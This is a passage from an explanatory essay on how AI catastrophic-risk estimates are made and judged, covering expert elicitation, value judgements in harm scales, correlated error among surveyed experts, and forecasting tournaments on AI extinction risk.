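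The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to work out how to avoid such conflicts. In its 1997 report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, the committee concluded that many of the main pitfalls were procedural rather than technical. It paid particular attention to how a study represents the range of expert opinion. Its rules set out four levels of study, with more elaborate procedures for more important or disputed questions, and require documentation and peer review.

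The committee kept a role for judgement by making a named person or team responsible for integrating the experts' views, and allowing them to depart from equal weights when they could justify it. It also set a goal that amounts to a test of procedural objectivity, which is that a study should represent the range of interpretations the wider informed technical community would have reached if it had carried out the study itself. By that standard, a single panel of nine volunteers with a 21% acceptance rate needs further argument to show that it represents the field. AI risk modellers also have a harder task than seismologists, who can consult long records of past earthquakes.

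### What would make the estimates more repeatable

Publishing the whole protocol is the easiest improvement. SaferAI has already released the wording of its four questions, the instructions for its simulated experts and an example of a complete model without AI. A team repeating the work would also need the briefing that each expert received, the rules for inviting and excluding people, and the exact version of any language model used, since a newer version is in effect a new panel.

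Analysts should also decide, before they see any answers, how to combine them, which curves to fit to each one, and what to do about an expert who misreads a question. They can still report what the other rules for combining answers would have given. In the three-expert example, an analyst who had committed to the mean would publish 7.0% and could report the median of 1.0% alongside it.

Neither measure can replace a repeat by separate teams. In the most informative design, some teams would receive SaferAI's finished ransomware model and recruit their own experts to fill in the numbers, which would show how much the estimate depends on the panel. Others would build the whole model themselves from a one-paragraph description of the attack, which would show how much the estimate depends on the model's structure. Jackson and colleagues note that modellers have no agreed structure for AI risks,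 which can make even comparing two groups' results difficult. Cybersecurity is the best place to begin because modellers can use MITRE ATT&CK as a common list of attack steps, and they have no equivalent for biological weapons or loss of control. SaferAI's human study of the ransomware scenario cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks, so a company or regulator that meant to act on such an estimate could afford a second one.

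## Which value judgements remain in a rule-bound estimate?

Murray and colleagues measure harm in US dollars. They acknowledge that cyberattacks can cause psychological and physical harm, and that an attack on critical infrastructure could kill people, but they count only economic harm for simplicity. If ten teams followed SaferAI's written rules exactly and reached the same figure, none would have given human deaths separate weight, and their agreement could not show whether this rule is better than one that counts deaths separately.

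Fixed rules still reassure outsiders, and the historian Theodore Porter traced how this trust grew over the past two centuries. He found that accountants gained credibility by applying the same inflexible rules to everyone, and in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) he extended the history to engineering and government offices. As Douglas summarises his work, officials who calculated by rule could extend their power into new areas and give people a reason to trust them with it. A taxpayer who suspects an inspector of favouring friends is reassured if all inspectors must use the same formula. A regulator who cannot judge an AI company's experts has a similar reason to ask for a calculation.

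Porter also saw a drawback to quantification. He wrote in 1992 that it imposes order only because it lets people set aside much that is "difficult or obscure." Douglas concludes that the values of whoever wrote the rules remain even when the person applying them has no personal discretion, and that this person may have to ignore evidence she would otherwise consider relevant. Douglas does see one advantage, which is that people who draft a procedure may make their values explicit, so that others can dispute them.

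### How sure is sure enough?

In the mid-twentieth century, defenders of value-free science allowed values to influence which questions scientists asked, but not how they weighed the evidence. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, describes this as a line between the context of discovery and the context of justification. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that justification involves values too. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question. We should demand much more confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is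 sound.

Douglas applied this argument, now known as the argument from inductive risk, to toxicology in 2000. Brown explains in *Is Science Really Value Free and Objective?* that scientists who demand a lot of evidence before calling a chemical toxic will pass some dangerous ones, while those who demand little will burden harmless ones with regulation. Even particle physicists face a similar choice. They announced the Higgs boson only when chance alone would produce such extreme data about once in 3.5 million times. They could have announced it sooner with a higher risk of error, or spent more time and money to lower that risk.

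In the classic reply, *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) proposed that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. If tests make it highly probable that a batch of vaccine contains no active polio virus, that probability might be high enough to justify vaccinating pet monkeys but not children, and the scientist cannot learn from the hypothesis who will receive the vaccine. The same finding can inform many decisions in which errors have different consequences, so no single standard of sufficient evidence suits them all. Jeffrey did not consider his proposal fully satisfactory, but he thought Rudner's argument led to it.

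A simple formula shows how the work would be divided. Suppose a regulator must decide whether to block an AI system that may be dangerous. Let p be the probability that it is dangerous, M the harm from releasing a dangerous system, and F the loss from blocking a safe one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M).

If M is 19 times F, the regulator should block the system when p exceeds 5%. If M is 99 times F, the threshold falls to 1%. Two regulators who accept the same estimate of 3% can therefore reasonably make opposite decisions. On Jeffrey's view, experts supply p and the people responsible for the decision supply F and M.

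Rudner anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so has judged the evidence sufficient. But an expert can be 30% confident of something without first accepting a second hypothesis about her own confidence. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but she defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly by distinguishing private from public decisions. An expert can keep a vague belief to herself, but when she advises a government she has to choose words or numbers to express it, and different choices risk different mistakes.

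AI risk modellers make many such choices before they have a probability to report. Murray and colleagues found that sources often give very different values for the same statistic, so someone has to choose among them. The team also treats each attack step as either a success or a failure, although an attacker may get into a network but leave traces that identify him. Then someone must choose a rule for combining the experts' answers, and in the earlier three-expert example this choice moved the estimate from 1.0% to 7.0%. Jeffrey's proposal is still worth following because it leaves the largest value judgement to people with the authority to make it, but it can't remove the smaller ones from the number they receive.

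### Which attacks the total includes

If a study covers one kind of attack, a defender of value-free science can fairly say that selecting scenarios is only a choice of topic. That defence fails when someone adds several scenarios together and presents the sum as the risk from AI, because every omitted scenario then counts as zero.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their preference for common attacks could bias the total. Experts suggested that AI might produce new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with an AI-driven worm. The team replies that these are probably a fairly small part of the risk over the next twelve months. That period may be long enough for an insurer pricing next year's policies, but a regulator writing rules for future systems needs to look further ahead. Within each scenario, the team also leaves out the possibility that attackers succeed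 by a route nobody has modelled. Modellers normally give this a small probability, called a "leak" term, but the team sets it to zero for simplicity.

Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may in effect give only lower bounds on risk. A lower bound can help a security team compare defences, but a regulator setting a safety limit needs to know how large the risk could be. Jackson and colleagues add that nobody has an objective criterion for when a set of scenarios is sufficient, and that the same model may be good enough for one use and inadequate for another. This is close to Rudner's argument that the required strength of evidence depends on what people will do with the result.

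Even calling the total a lower bound may be too strong. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have complete access to an AI system's dangerous capabilities, and they leave out any new defences because attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. Both choices raise the estimates. A total can therefore omit most kinds of attack and still overstate the damage from those it includes. Anyone who calls it a lower bound has to argue that the omitted damage is greater than the overstatement.

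### Deaths and dollars on one scale

Modellers who include more than economic damage need a way to compare different harms. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a Delphi panel to spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Examples of catastrophic harm were more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, and civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

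If the lower limits for deaths and money are equivalent, each death counts as much as $100,000. Two levels down, the "substantial" category starts at one casualty or $1 million. On this reading, each victim of the largest disasters gets about a tenth as much weight as a victim at the "substantial" level. Saeri and colleagues adapted existing scales and did not set out to price lives. They warn that the entries at each level may not be equivalent, and suggest, for instance, that permanent authoritarian rule might belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths.

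The financial threshold for a catastrophe was originally $10 billion. The team raised it after a pilot, partly because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a $50 billion loss is too large to be "severe" and too small to be "catastrophic". The study's prominent finding, that experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, depends on these thresholds. Saeri and colleagues note that small changes to the thresholds could move individual risks across the 10% line.

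Averaging the levels involves another judgement. The team numbers them from 1 to 5 and reports mean severity. A risk certain to cause substantial harm scores 3, as does one with equal chances of negligible and catastrophic harm. But if the harm is financial, the first costs at most $100 million and the second has an expected cost of at least $50 billion.

The value placed on a death can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In an invented example, one attack disables a hospital network, causing 20 deaths and $50 million in damage, while another hits a bank and costs $400 million but kills nobody.

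| Value given to each death | Hospital attack | Bank attack |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in a dollars-only model | $50 million | $400 million |
| $100,000 | $52 million | $400 million |
| $20 million | $450 million | $400 million |

The hospital attack is worse if a death counts for more than $17.5 million. Whether a death should count for that much is a value judgement that an analyst can't settle by gathering more evidence about hacking.

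### Where "catastrophic" begins

The $20 million in the table comes from a similar reading of California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI systems. In Jackson and colleagues' summary, developers must assess catastrophic risks, meaning those that "could plausibly contribute" to an event that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Dividing $1 billion by 50 deaths gives $20 million per death, 200 times the ratio in the Delphi study. Anyone who uses this definition to sort risks treats the two thresholds as equally bad, even if the legislators did not.

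The two definitions also set very different thresholds for catastrophe. An accident that killed 60 people would be catastrophic under the Californian definition but only "substantial", the middle level, in the Delphi study. A $2 billion loss would be catastrophic under the Californian definition and "severe" in the study. Both definitions can be sensible. A low threshold suits a law that requires companies to investigate a danger, since a false alarm means some extra analysis. The same threshold would be harder to defend if crossing it meant an automatic ban.

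A limit on acceptable risk also needs a probability. Murray and colleagues note that in American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. "Could plausibly contribute" gives no number. Saeri and colleagues describe their 10% line as a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold. Later they write that many risk-governance frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. This second statement concerns what a society should tolerate, which the panel's probabilities cannot settle. That also depends on the cost of reducing each risk, which the study did not examine.

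### Guiding a choice or replacing the evidence

Brown limits the role of values to genuine contingencies, where the evidence and good practice leave informed people with more than one reasonable option. An analyst with two equally credible figures for ransomware losses may use the higher one because she thinks underestimating the danger would be worse than overestimating it. She is no longer detached in Douglas's sense if she discards a credible figure because of the conclusion it supports, whether she drops a low one that weakens the case for regulation or a high one that threatens her company's product launch.

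The distinction is harder to maintain over a long series of choices. The invented ransomware estimate of $31.5 million is the product of six inputs. A cautious analyst who raises each input by 25% gets $120 million, while an optimistic one who lowers each by 25% gets $5.6 million. They might defend every adjustment as reasonable, yet their totals differ by a factor of 21, and a reader who sees only the totals can't tell how much of the gap comes from evidence. Analysts can avoid this by using their best estimate for every input and adding any safety margin once, at the end, where the decision-maker can see and change it.

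### Letting others challenge the choices

Rudner thought that objectivity required scientists to keep making value judgements but to make them consciously. He wrote that objectivity lies at least partly in "becoming precise about what value judgments are being and might have been made." An AI risk modeller could state, before seeing the results, which error she is trying harder to avoid. She could then list the choices she made because of this preference and the figure each alternative would have produced.

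The modeller could also report results under several harm scales. If one risk ranks highest whether a death is valued at $100,000 or $20 million, critics don't need to settle the value of a life before acting on the ranking. If the ranking changes, she can publish the value at which it does, such as the $17.5 million in the hospital example, and readers can apply their own values.

The people who bear the risk have a claim to choose the severity scale. Saeri and colleagues tested their scale on six experts, and people qualified for the main panel through professional experience or research. That panel judged AI users and the wider public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks. The team suggests a separate Delphi study to agree on a better scale. A panel of experts might make the levels more consistent, but the public would still have no say in how their losses are weighed. A citizens' panel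 could give them a say. Its members might struggle to imagine disasters that have never happened, and it would need to include people who would lose a useful AI system if the limits were too strict. But they would be deciding which losses matter most, which doesn't require estimating how often malware works and isn't something a malware specialist has special authority to decide.

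## Is agreement among many experts evidence that they are right?

A citizens' panel could decide which losses matter most, but somebody still has to estimate how likely those losses are, and policymakers often want to know what most experts think. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues, led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks in a three-round Delphi study. Of those experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

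Experts estimated severity only for the risks they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. They considered one future in which governments and companies take no new precautions aimed at AI ("business as usual") and another in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks ("pragmatic mitigations"). The table shows the average estimated chance of catastrophe by 2030, on the study's own harm scale, for the five risks the panel rated most severe overall.

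| Risk | Experts claiming knowledge of it | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | Below 10% |

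The study's finding that 18 of the 24 risks reached 10% assumes business as usual. Even with mitigations, the average stayed above 10% for five risks and at or above 5% for all 24, although the experts may have had quite different mitigations in mind.

### What the averages hide

The experts mostly expected harm near the middle of the scale, but they disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe. We can roughly estimate their disagreement from the published 95% intervals. The half-width of such an interval around an average is about 1.96 × s/√n, where n is the number of answers and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically lie from the average. For dangerous capabilities, 120 experts gave an average of 21.5% with a half-width of 4.75 points, so s is about 27 points. Since nobody can answer below zero, a standard deviation larger than the average means many low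 answers and a few very high ones. If three-quarters of the experts had answered 6% and the rest 68%, the average and interval would be almost the same, even though no expert had answered 21.5%.

Saeri and colleagues set a strict test of consensus for other questions, such as who is most vulnerable to each risk. At least 90% of answers had to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale. They set no such test for severity, because panellists answered by spreading percentages over several levels of harm. The finding about 18 risks therefore describes averages and doesn't show that the panel agreed. When the 272 experts each chose the three risks that worried them most, only 27% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice.

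The estimates for separate risks don't give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because one disaster could count under several headings. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, for instance, fits both of the top two rows. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If the risks overlapped completely, the chance would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined chance, and they warn against inferring a high one.

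They also caution that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies." This caution is easy to miss in the team's public summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which states in a heading that 18 risk domains "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes." The sentence beneath attributes the judgement to experts, but someone who reads only the heading will take the figure for a real-world frequency.

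### Ten people and one clock

If every expert had independently answered 20%, the result would have concordant objectivity. Convergent objectivity requires different ways of investigating to reach the same answer. People easily mistake concordant objectivity for convergent objectivity because many sources agree in both cases. For example, ten people in a town square may all tell a visitor the same time because they all looked at the church clock. If the clock is slow, asking an eleventh person who looked at it would not reveal the error, but checking a phone that gets its time from a satellite would.

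Douglas explains that concordance in a poll gives some protection against one person's eccentric values, because those values cannot create agreement among many people. It gives no protection against values that the whole group shares, which may lead everyone to disregard the same part of the evidence. In a Delphi study, even concordance is weaker after the first round, because the participants have seen one another's answers and no longer judge separately.

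### How many independent experts is a panel worth?

The effect of shared error can be calculated. Treat each expert's error as the sum of a part that everyone shares and a part that is hers alone. Let σ² be the variance of one expert's error, which is its average squared size if errors are as likely to be high as low. Let r be the correlation between any two experts' errors, which here equals the shared part's fraction of that variance. Averaging n experts shrinks the individual parts but leaves the shared part untouched, so the variance of the average is

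σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of m fully independent experts would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the panel is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

| Experts polled | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| 84 | 84 | 46 | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| 272 | 272 | 73 | 9.7 | 3.3 |
| 2,778 | 2,778 | 97 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

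At a correlation of 0.1, 272 experts are equivalent to about 10 independent ones, and at 0.3, to about 3. Polling ten times as many people hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent experts, m, can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. The formula assumes that all experts are equally reliable and equally weighted, and that every pair has the same correlation. Real panels don't fit these assumptions exactly, but if the whole panel shares some error, there is still a limit to how much adding experts can help.

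For the same reason, a narrow interval around an average doesn't show that the average is close to the truth. Suppose experts estimate a percentage, their shared error is typically 10 points, and their individual errors are typically 30. Then r is 10²/(10² + 30²), or 0.1. Averaging 272 answers reduces the individual part of the error from 30 points to 1.8. An analyst who calculates a 95% interval from the spread of the answers will get about ±3.6 points, but with the shared error included, the interval should be about ±20 points. She can't detect the shared error from the answers, because it shifts them all by the same amount. To estimate r, she would need questions whose outcomes are already known, and there are none for AI catastrophes.

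Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give a similar warning about their own surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Their interval for when AI will outperform people at every task was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. They attribute this to surveying nearly four times as many researchers, not to closer agreement among the researchers' predictions.

### How experts could be wrong together

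Nobody has measured r for AI risk specialists, but it probably isn't zero, because specialists in a young field are likely to have read many of the same reports and argued over the same scenarios. The Delphi study also gave all its panellists the same 24 definitions and, in later rounds, the same comments and AI-written summaries of those comments. If a summary left out a good objection, every panellist received the same incomplete summary.

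Experts may also share errors because of how they were recruited. Saeri and colleagues found experts in four ways: they invited people from a database of authors, conference attendees and professional contacts; invited people whom participants nominated; posted a public form on which people could nominate themselves; and approached people through professional networks. Of the 826 people invited by the first two routes, 163 (20%) completed the survey. People tend to nominate colleagues they respect, who may well think as they do. The team acknowledges that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than the rest of the field, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own specialities.

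A self-selected group can give very different answers from surveyed AI researchers, as an audience at Harvard University did. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the audience's answers to a question adapted from the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, on the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Before the event, the audience's average answer was 50.5%. The 1,321 AI researchers who answered the original question gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. Selection probably explains much of the gap but not all of it, because the organisers also changed the wording slightly, offered ranges instead of a blank to fill in, and asked more than two years later, when AI systems were far more capable.

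Survey teams can check for some kinds of selection. For an earlier survey in the same series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers looked up the seniority and citation counts of both respondents and non-respondents. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but of two professors with equally long careers, the one who worries much more about AI may be keener to reply. A biased sample can still forecast some things well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the typical participant in one forecasting survey as a junior AI professional who fears terrible consequences from advanced AI, yet the group's median forecasts for tests of AI research skills were mostly accurate.

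### The same question in other words

The best evidence of shared error in AI surveys comes from changes of wording. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. For some questions, they asked a randomly chosen half in which year the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half for the chance that it would happen within a given number of years. Both versions ask about the same beliefs. Yet for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the 50% point was 17 years away in answers to the first version and 34 years away in answers to the second.

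Changing the event's description had an even larger effect. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could take over every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is presumably made up of tasks, so the dates ought to be close. The team does not know why the dates differ by almost 70 years. One possible reason is that only the people asked about occupations had to think about particular jobs first, such as truck driver and surgeon. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

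If the team had used only the first version of the milestone question, it would have reported 17 years. Asking ten times as many people would have narrowed the interval around 17 without revealing that another wording led to 34. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* found such effects in all its prediction questions, and found no clear guidance on which version yields more accurate answers.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, used an open question to ask researchers what one thing worried them most. In the 2024 responses, only 3% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) or misinformation (9%). The team argues that asking for probabilities of extinction hides the diversity and uncertainty of researchers' views. But the team's own question has a similar limitation, because it allows only one worry. A researcher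 who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry most about fraud, so the 3% does not contradict the 5% median in the earlier survey. Selection is a concern here too, as the team sent 99,516 invitations and analysed 4,260 responses. Grace and colleagues also reported more uncertainty than the team's criticism suggests. Of the respondents who thought good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones.

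Two experts can give the same number and mean different things by it. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in one of these surveys, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism. Grace replied that it was important to know where most AI researchers stood. An answer of 10% does show how worried someone is, but if one respondent imagines an engineered virus and another imagines an AI system seizing control of a power grid, their matching answers don't support either threat model. The Delphi study gave its experts more detailed definitions, but Saeri and colleagues accept that panellists may still have pictured different routes to the same level of harm.

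Analysts can introduce a further error when they report the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a scenario of rapid AI progress best matched events. It first presented the average answer, 23%, as if it were the probability of the scenario. But an expert could be certain both that 23% of her colleagues would choose the rapid scenario and that the scenario would not happen. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, the institute corrected the wording after critics objected.

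### Who counts as an expert

Saeri and colleagues admitted people with two years of relevant experience or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Grace and colleagues required a recent publication at a leading AI venue. O'Donovan and colleagues invited people who had written AI papers in an online archive, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Each definition of an expert is reasonable but favours a different kind of knowledge. A machine-learning researcher may know what an AI system can do but not how hospitals recover from an attack, and a governance specialist who knows the law may misjudge the technology.

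Experts' forecasts also vary with their backgrounds. Grace and colleagues found that researchers with a first degree from Asia expected machines to surpass people at every task significantly sooner than those with one from North America did. In the Delphi study, 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America, and only nine said they worked for a company building the most advanced AI systems. Including more of these employees would have added first-hand knowledge, but also more people with a financial interest in the answers.

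### When companies list the same threats

Agreement among AI companies raises the same problem. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three came to address biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that automate AI research. If each had reached its list by studying the dangers separately, the overlap would be good evidence that these threats deserve attention.

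But the later companies could read the earlier frameworks, and staff and outside advisers move between companies. Regulation now makes the lists more alike. The EU's code of practice requires its signatories to assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A company may list these four only because the code requires it.

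Companies could arrive at similar lists by copying one another or by discovering the same risks independently. A teacher who suspects two pupils of copying learns little from their matching correct answers, which they could have reached separately, but much more from an identical and unusual mistake. An investigator could likewise look for odd category boundaries or surprising omissions that several companies share. It would be even more useful if companies published the scenarios they considered and rejected, with dates and reasons. Until they do, it is safer to treat the shared items as roughly one judgement that several companies have endorsed. That judgement may well be sound, since copying a good list is often sensible, but the number of companies adds little support.

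### What polls do well

Much of this criticism applies only when someone treats a poll as a measurement of risk. In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team behind the open-ended survey makes a more modest claim, that expert views are valuable because they show how people who influence the technology currently perceive its risks. A poll measures such perceptions directly. Sandle's (2026) *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reports that over half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development, which gives a government important information about opinion in the field, whether or not the researchers are right.

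Polls also show where experts disagree, which a single adviser cannot do. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of national security professionals, 93% favoured some regulatory standard for AI. They split over whether operators could regain control of a rogue AI system built for cyber operations: 48% said this depended entirely on how the system was built and deployed, 28% were somewhat confident, and 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible. A minister who saw only the 93% figure would miss this technical dispute, which bears on what the standard should require.

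Averages have a mathematical advantage over single experts as well. For any set of estimates of a quantity,

(error of the average)² = average of the (individual errors)² − variance of the estimates.

Suppose three experts put the number of criminal groups at 20, 50 and 110, and the true number is 50. Their squared errors are 900, 0 and 3,600, which average 1,500. The average of their estimates, 60, has a squared error of 100. The difference, 1,400, is the variance of the estimates. Since variance is never negative, the average estimate always does at least as well, by this measure, as an expert picked at random would do on average. The second expert did better than the average, but nobody could have known beforehand which expert to choose. Averaging has no advantage if all the experts make the same error, because then their estimates don't vary.

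A panel can be well worth consulting even when its members share much of their error. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, the average of 272 experts is only about as accurate as the average of three independent ones, but its typical error is still 45% smaller than a single expert's. Ten experts would achieve most of that reduction.

### Making agreement count for more

After the first few dozen experts, a survey team gains more from recruiting different kinds of people than from recruiting more of the same kind. Suppose experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3 within each of two professions and no correlation between them. A panel of 272 people from one profession then provides as much information as 3.3 independent experts, while a panel with 136 from each provides as much as 6.6. For cyberattacks, the second profession might be insurers or investigators who work from claims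 and case files. Their errors would probably still be somewhat correlated with the specialists', but even partial independence would help.

Researchers should also draw a random sample from a defined list and try hard to reach a small random group of those who don't reply. If these reluctant respondents are much less worried, the team can correct the average. A study that accepts volunteers can report their answers separately from those of invited experts. Every team can randomly split its sample between at least two wordings of its main question and publish the results for each, as Grace and colleagues did. If the answers differ by a factor of two, telling readers so is more useful than giving them a narrow interval.

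Finally, each expert could state which threat model she had in mind and which evidence influenced her most. If 60 of 84 experts on weapons and cyberattacks relied on the same two reports, the poll would mostly measure the influence of those reports, and the analysts could check whether the reports were right.

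## Does argument between experts improve their risk estimates?

Experts who have written down their reasons can argue about them, and a good objection may expose an error that the whole panel shares. In two tests of this, specialists and skilled forecasters argued for weeks or months about the chance that AI destroys humanity, and ended almost as far apart as they began. But when critics went through a published AI forecast in 2025, its central date moved by more than two years. Argument seems to improve estimates most where both sides agree on a way to show that one of them is wrong.

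### Longino's four conditions

Helen Longino's *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) gives four conditions that Douglas adopts as making a group's inquiry more objective in the interactive sense. The group needs recognised venues for criticism, such as journals or review meetings. Its members need some shared standards, so that a critic can appeal to something the other side accepts. They must respond to criticism by changing their claims when an objection is good. They must also share intellectual authority equally, so that a junior analyst's objection counts for as much as the same objection from a famous professor.

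Longino calls criticism "transformative" when it can change what the group believes. A company that invites comments on a threat model but publishes it without correcting its known errors has provided a venue for criticism without responding to it.

The tension Douglas sees between shared standards and diversity is hard to avoid in AI risk because people disagree about what counts as evidence. If a panel admits only people who accept long theoretical arguments about future AI systems, it will exclude many sceptics. It may keep them if it sets no shared standard of evidence, but its members will then struggle to give one another reasons to change their minds.

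### Four months of argument in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to make people argue. From June to October 2022, 169 participants forecast dangers from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other sources. Some were specialists, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-run forecasts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that participants refined their forecasts in teams over four stages and that each team summarised its members' main arguments. Participants could win prizes for good written reasons.

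The organisers could not pay forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so they used *reciprocal scoring* for distant questions. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters. They scored higher when these predictions were more accurate. The method gives people a reason to understand their opponents, but it also rewards someone who correctly predicts a mistaken consensus.

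| Median estimate | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |

In the forecasting tournament reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts answered questions about extinction, which included any fall in population below 5,000. After four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's forecasts.

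The way participants argued may be part of the explanation. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, several of them described slow written exchanges between mostly anonymous usernames. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another had wanted to set up calls to dig into the disagreements. Commenters also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which left fewer experts to argue with.

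Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation. Ideal reasoners with weak evidence about the future should have learned something from one another. People who look for evidence that confirms their views would behave more like the participants, especially when no result could prove them wrong for decades. In support, the team found that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These believers also overestimated how much long-run AI risk other people saw.

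This doesn't show that the superforecasters were right. Participants who were better at predicting others' answers tended to give lower risks, and superforecasters were better at this than experts. But Hadshar explains that this advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, and that the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together, so they may know one another's habits. The institute's later comparison of short-run accuracy found no overall difference between the two groups, which gives neither a reason to defer to the other.

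Much of the written argument was about steps in a threat model. Sceptical participants argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. Others replied that AI could use many methods, including engineered diseases, and might need to succeed only once.

A follow-up survey tested whether the groups disagreed mainly about when powerful AI would arrive. Among respondents, the experts' original median for extinction by 2100 was 2%, about nine times the superforecasters' 0.225%. When the organisers asked both groups to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070, the medians rose to 6% and 1%, a ratio of six. When they also extended the deadline to 2200, the medians were 7% and 3%, a ratio of just over two. The follow-up used a slightly different question, so the comparison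 with the original forecasts is rough, but the ratio fell less when both groups assumed the same technology than when they also allowed another century for it to do harm.

### Twenty-two people chosen for disagreeing

The institute's next exercise avoided many of the tournament's practical problems. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, which Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* as a method in which opposing scientists jointly design tests of their competing hypotheses. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, both sides read background material, debated online and held video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours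 and the median concerned participant 31.

The concerned and sceptical participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap shrank by about a fifth, but argument wasn't the only cause. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

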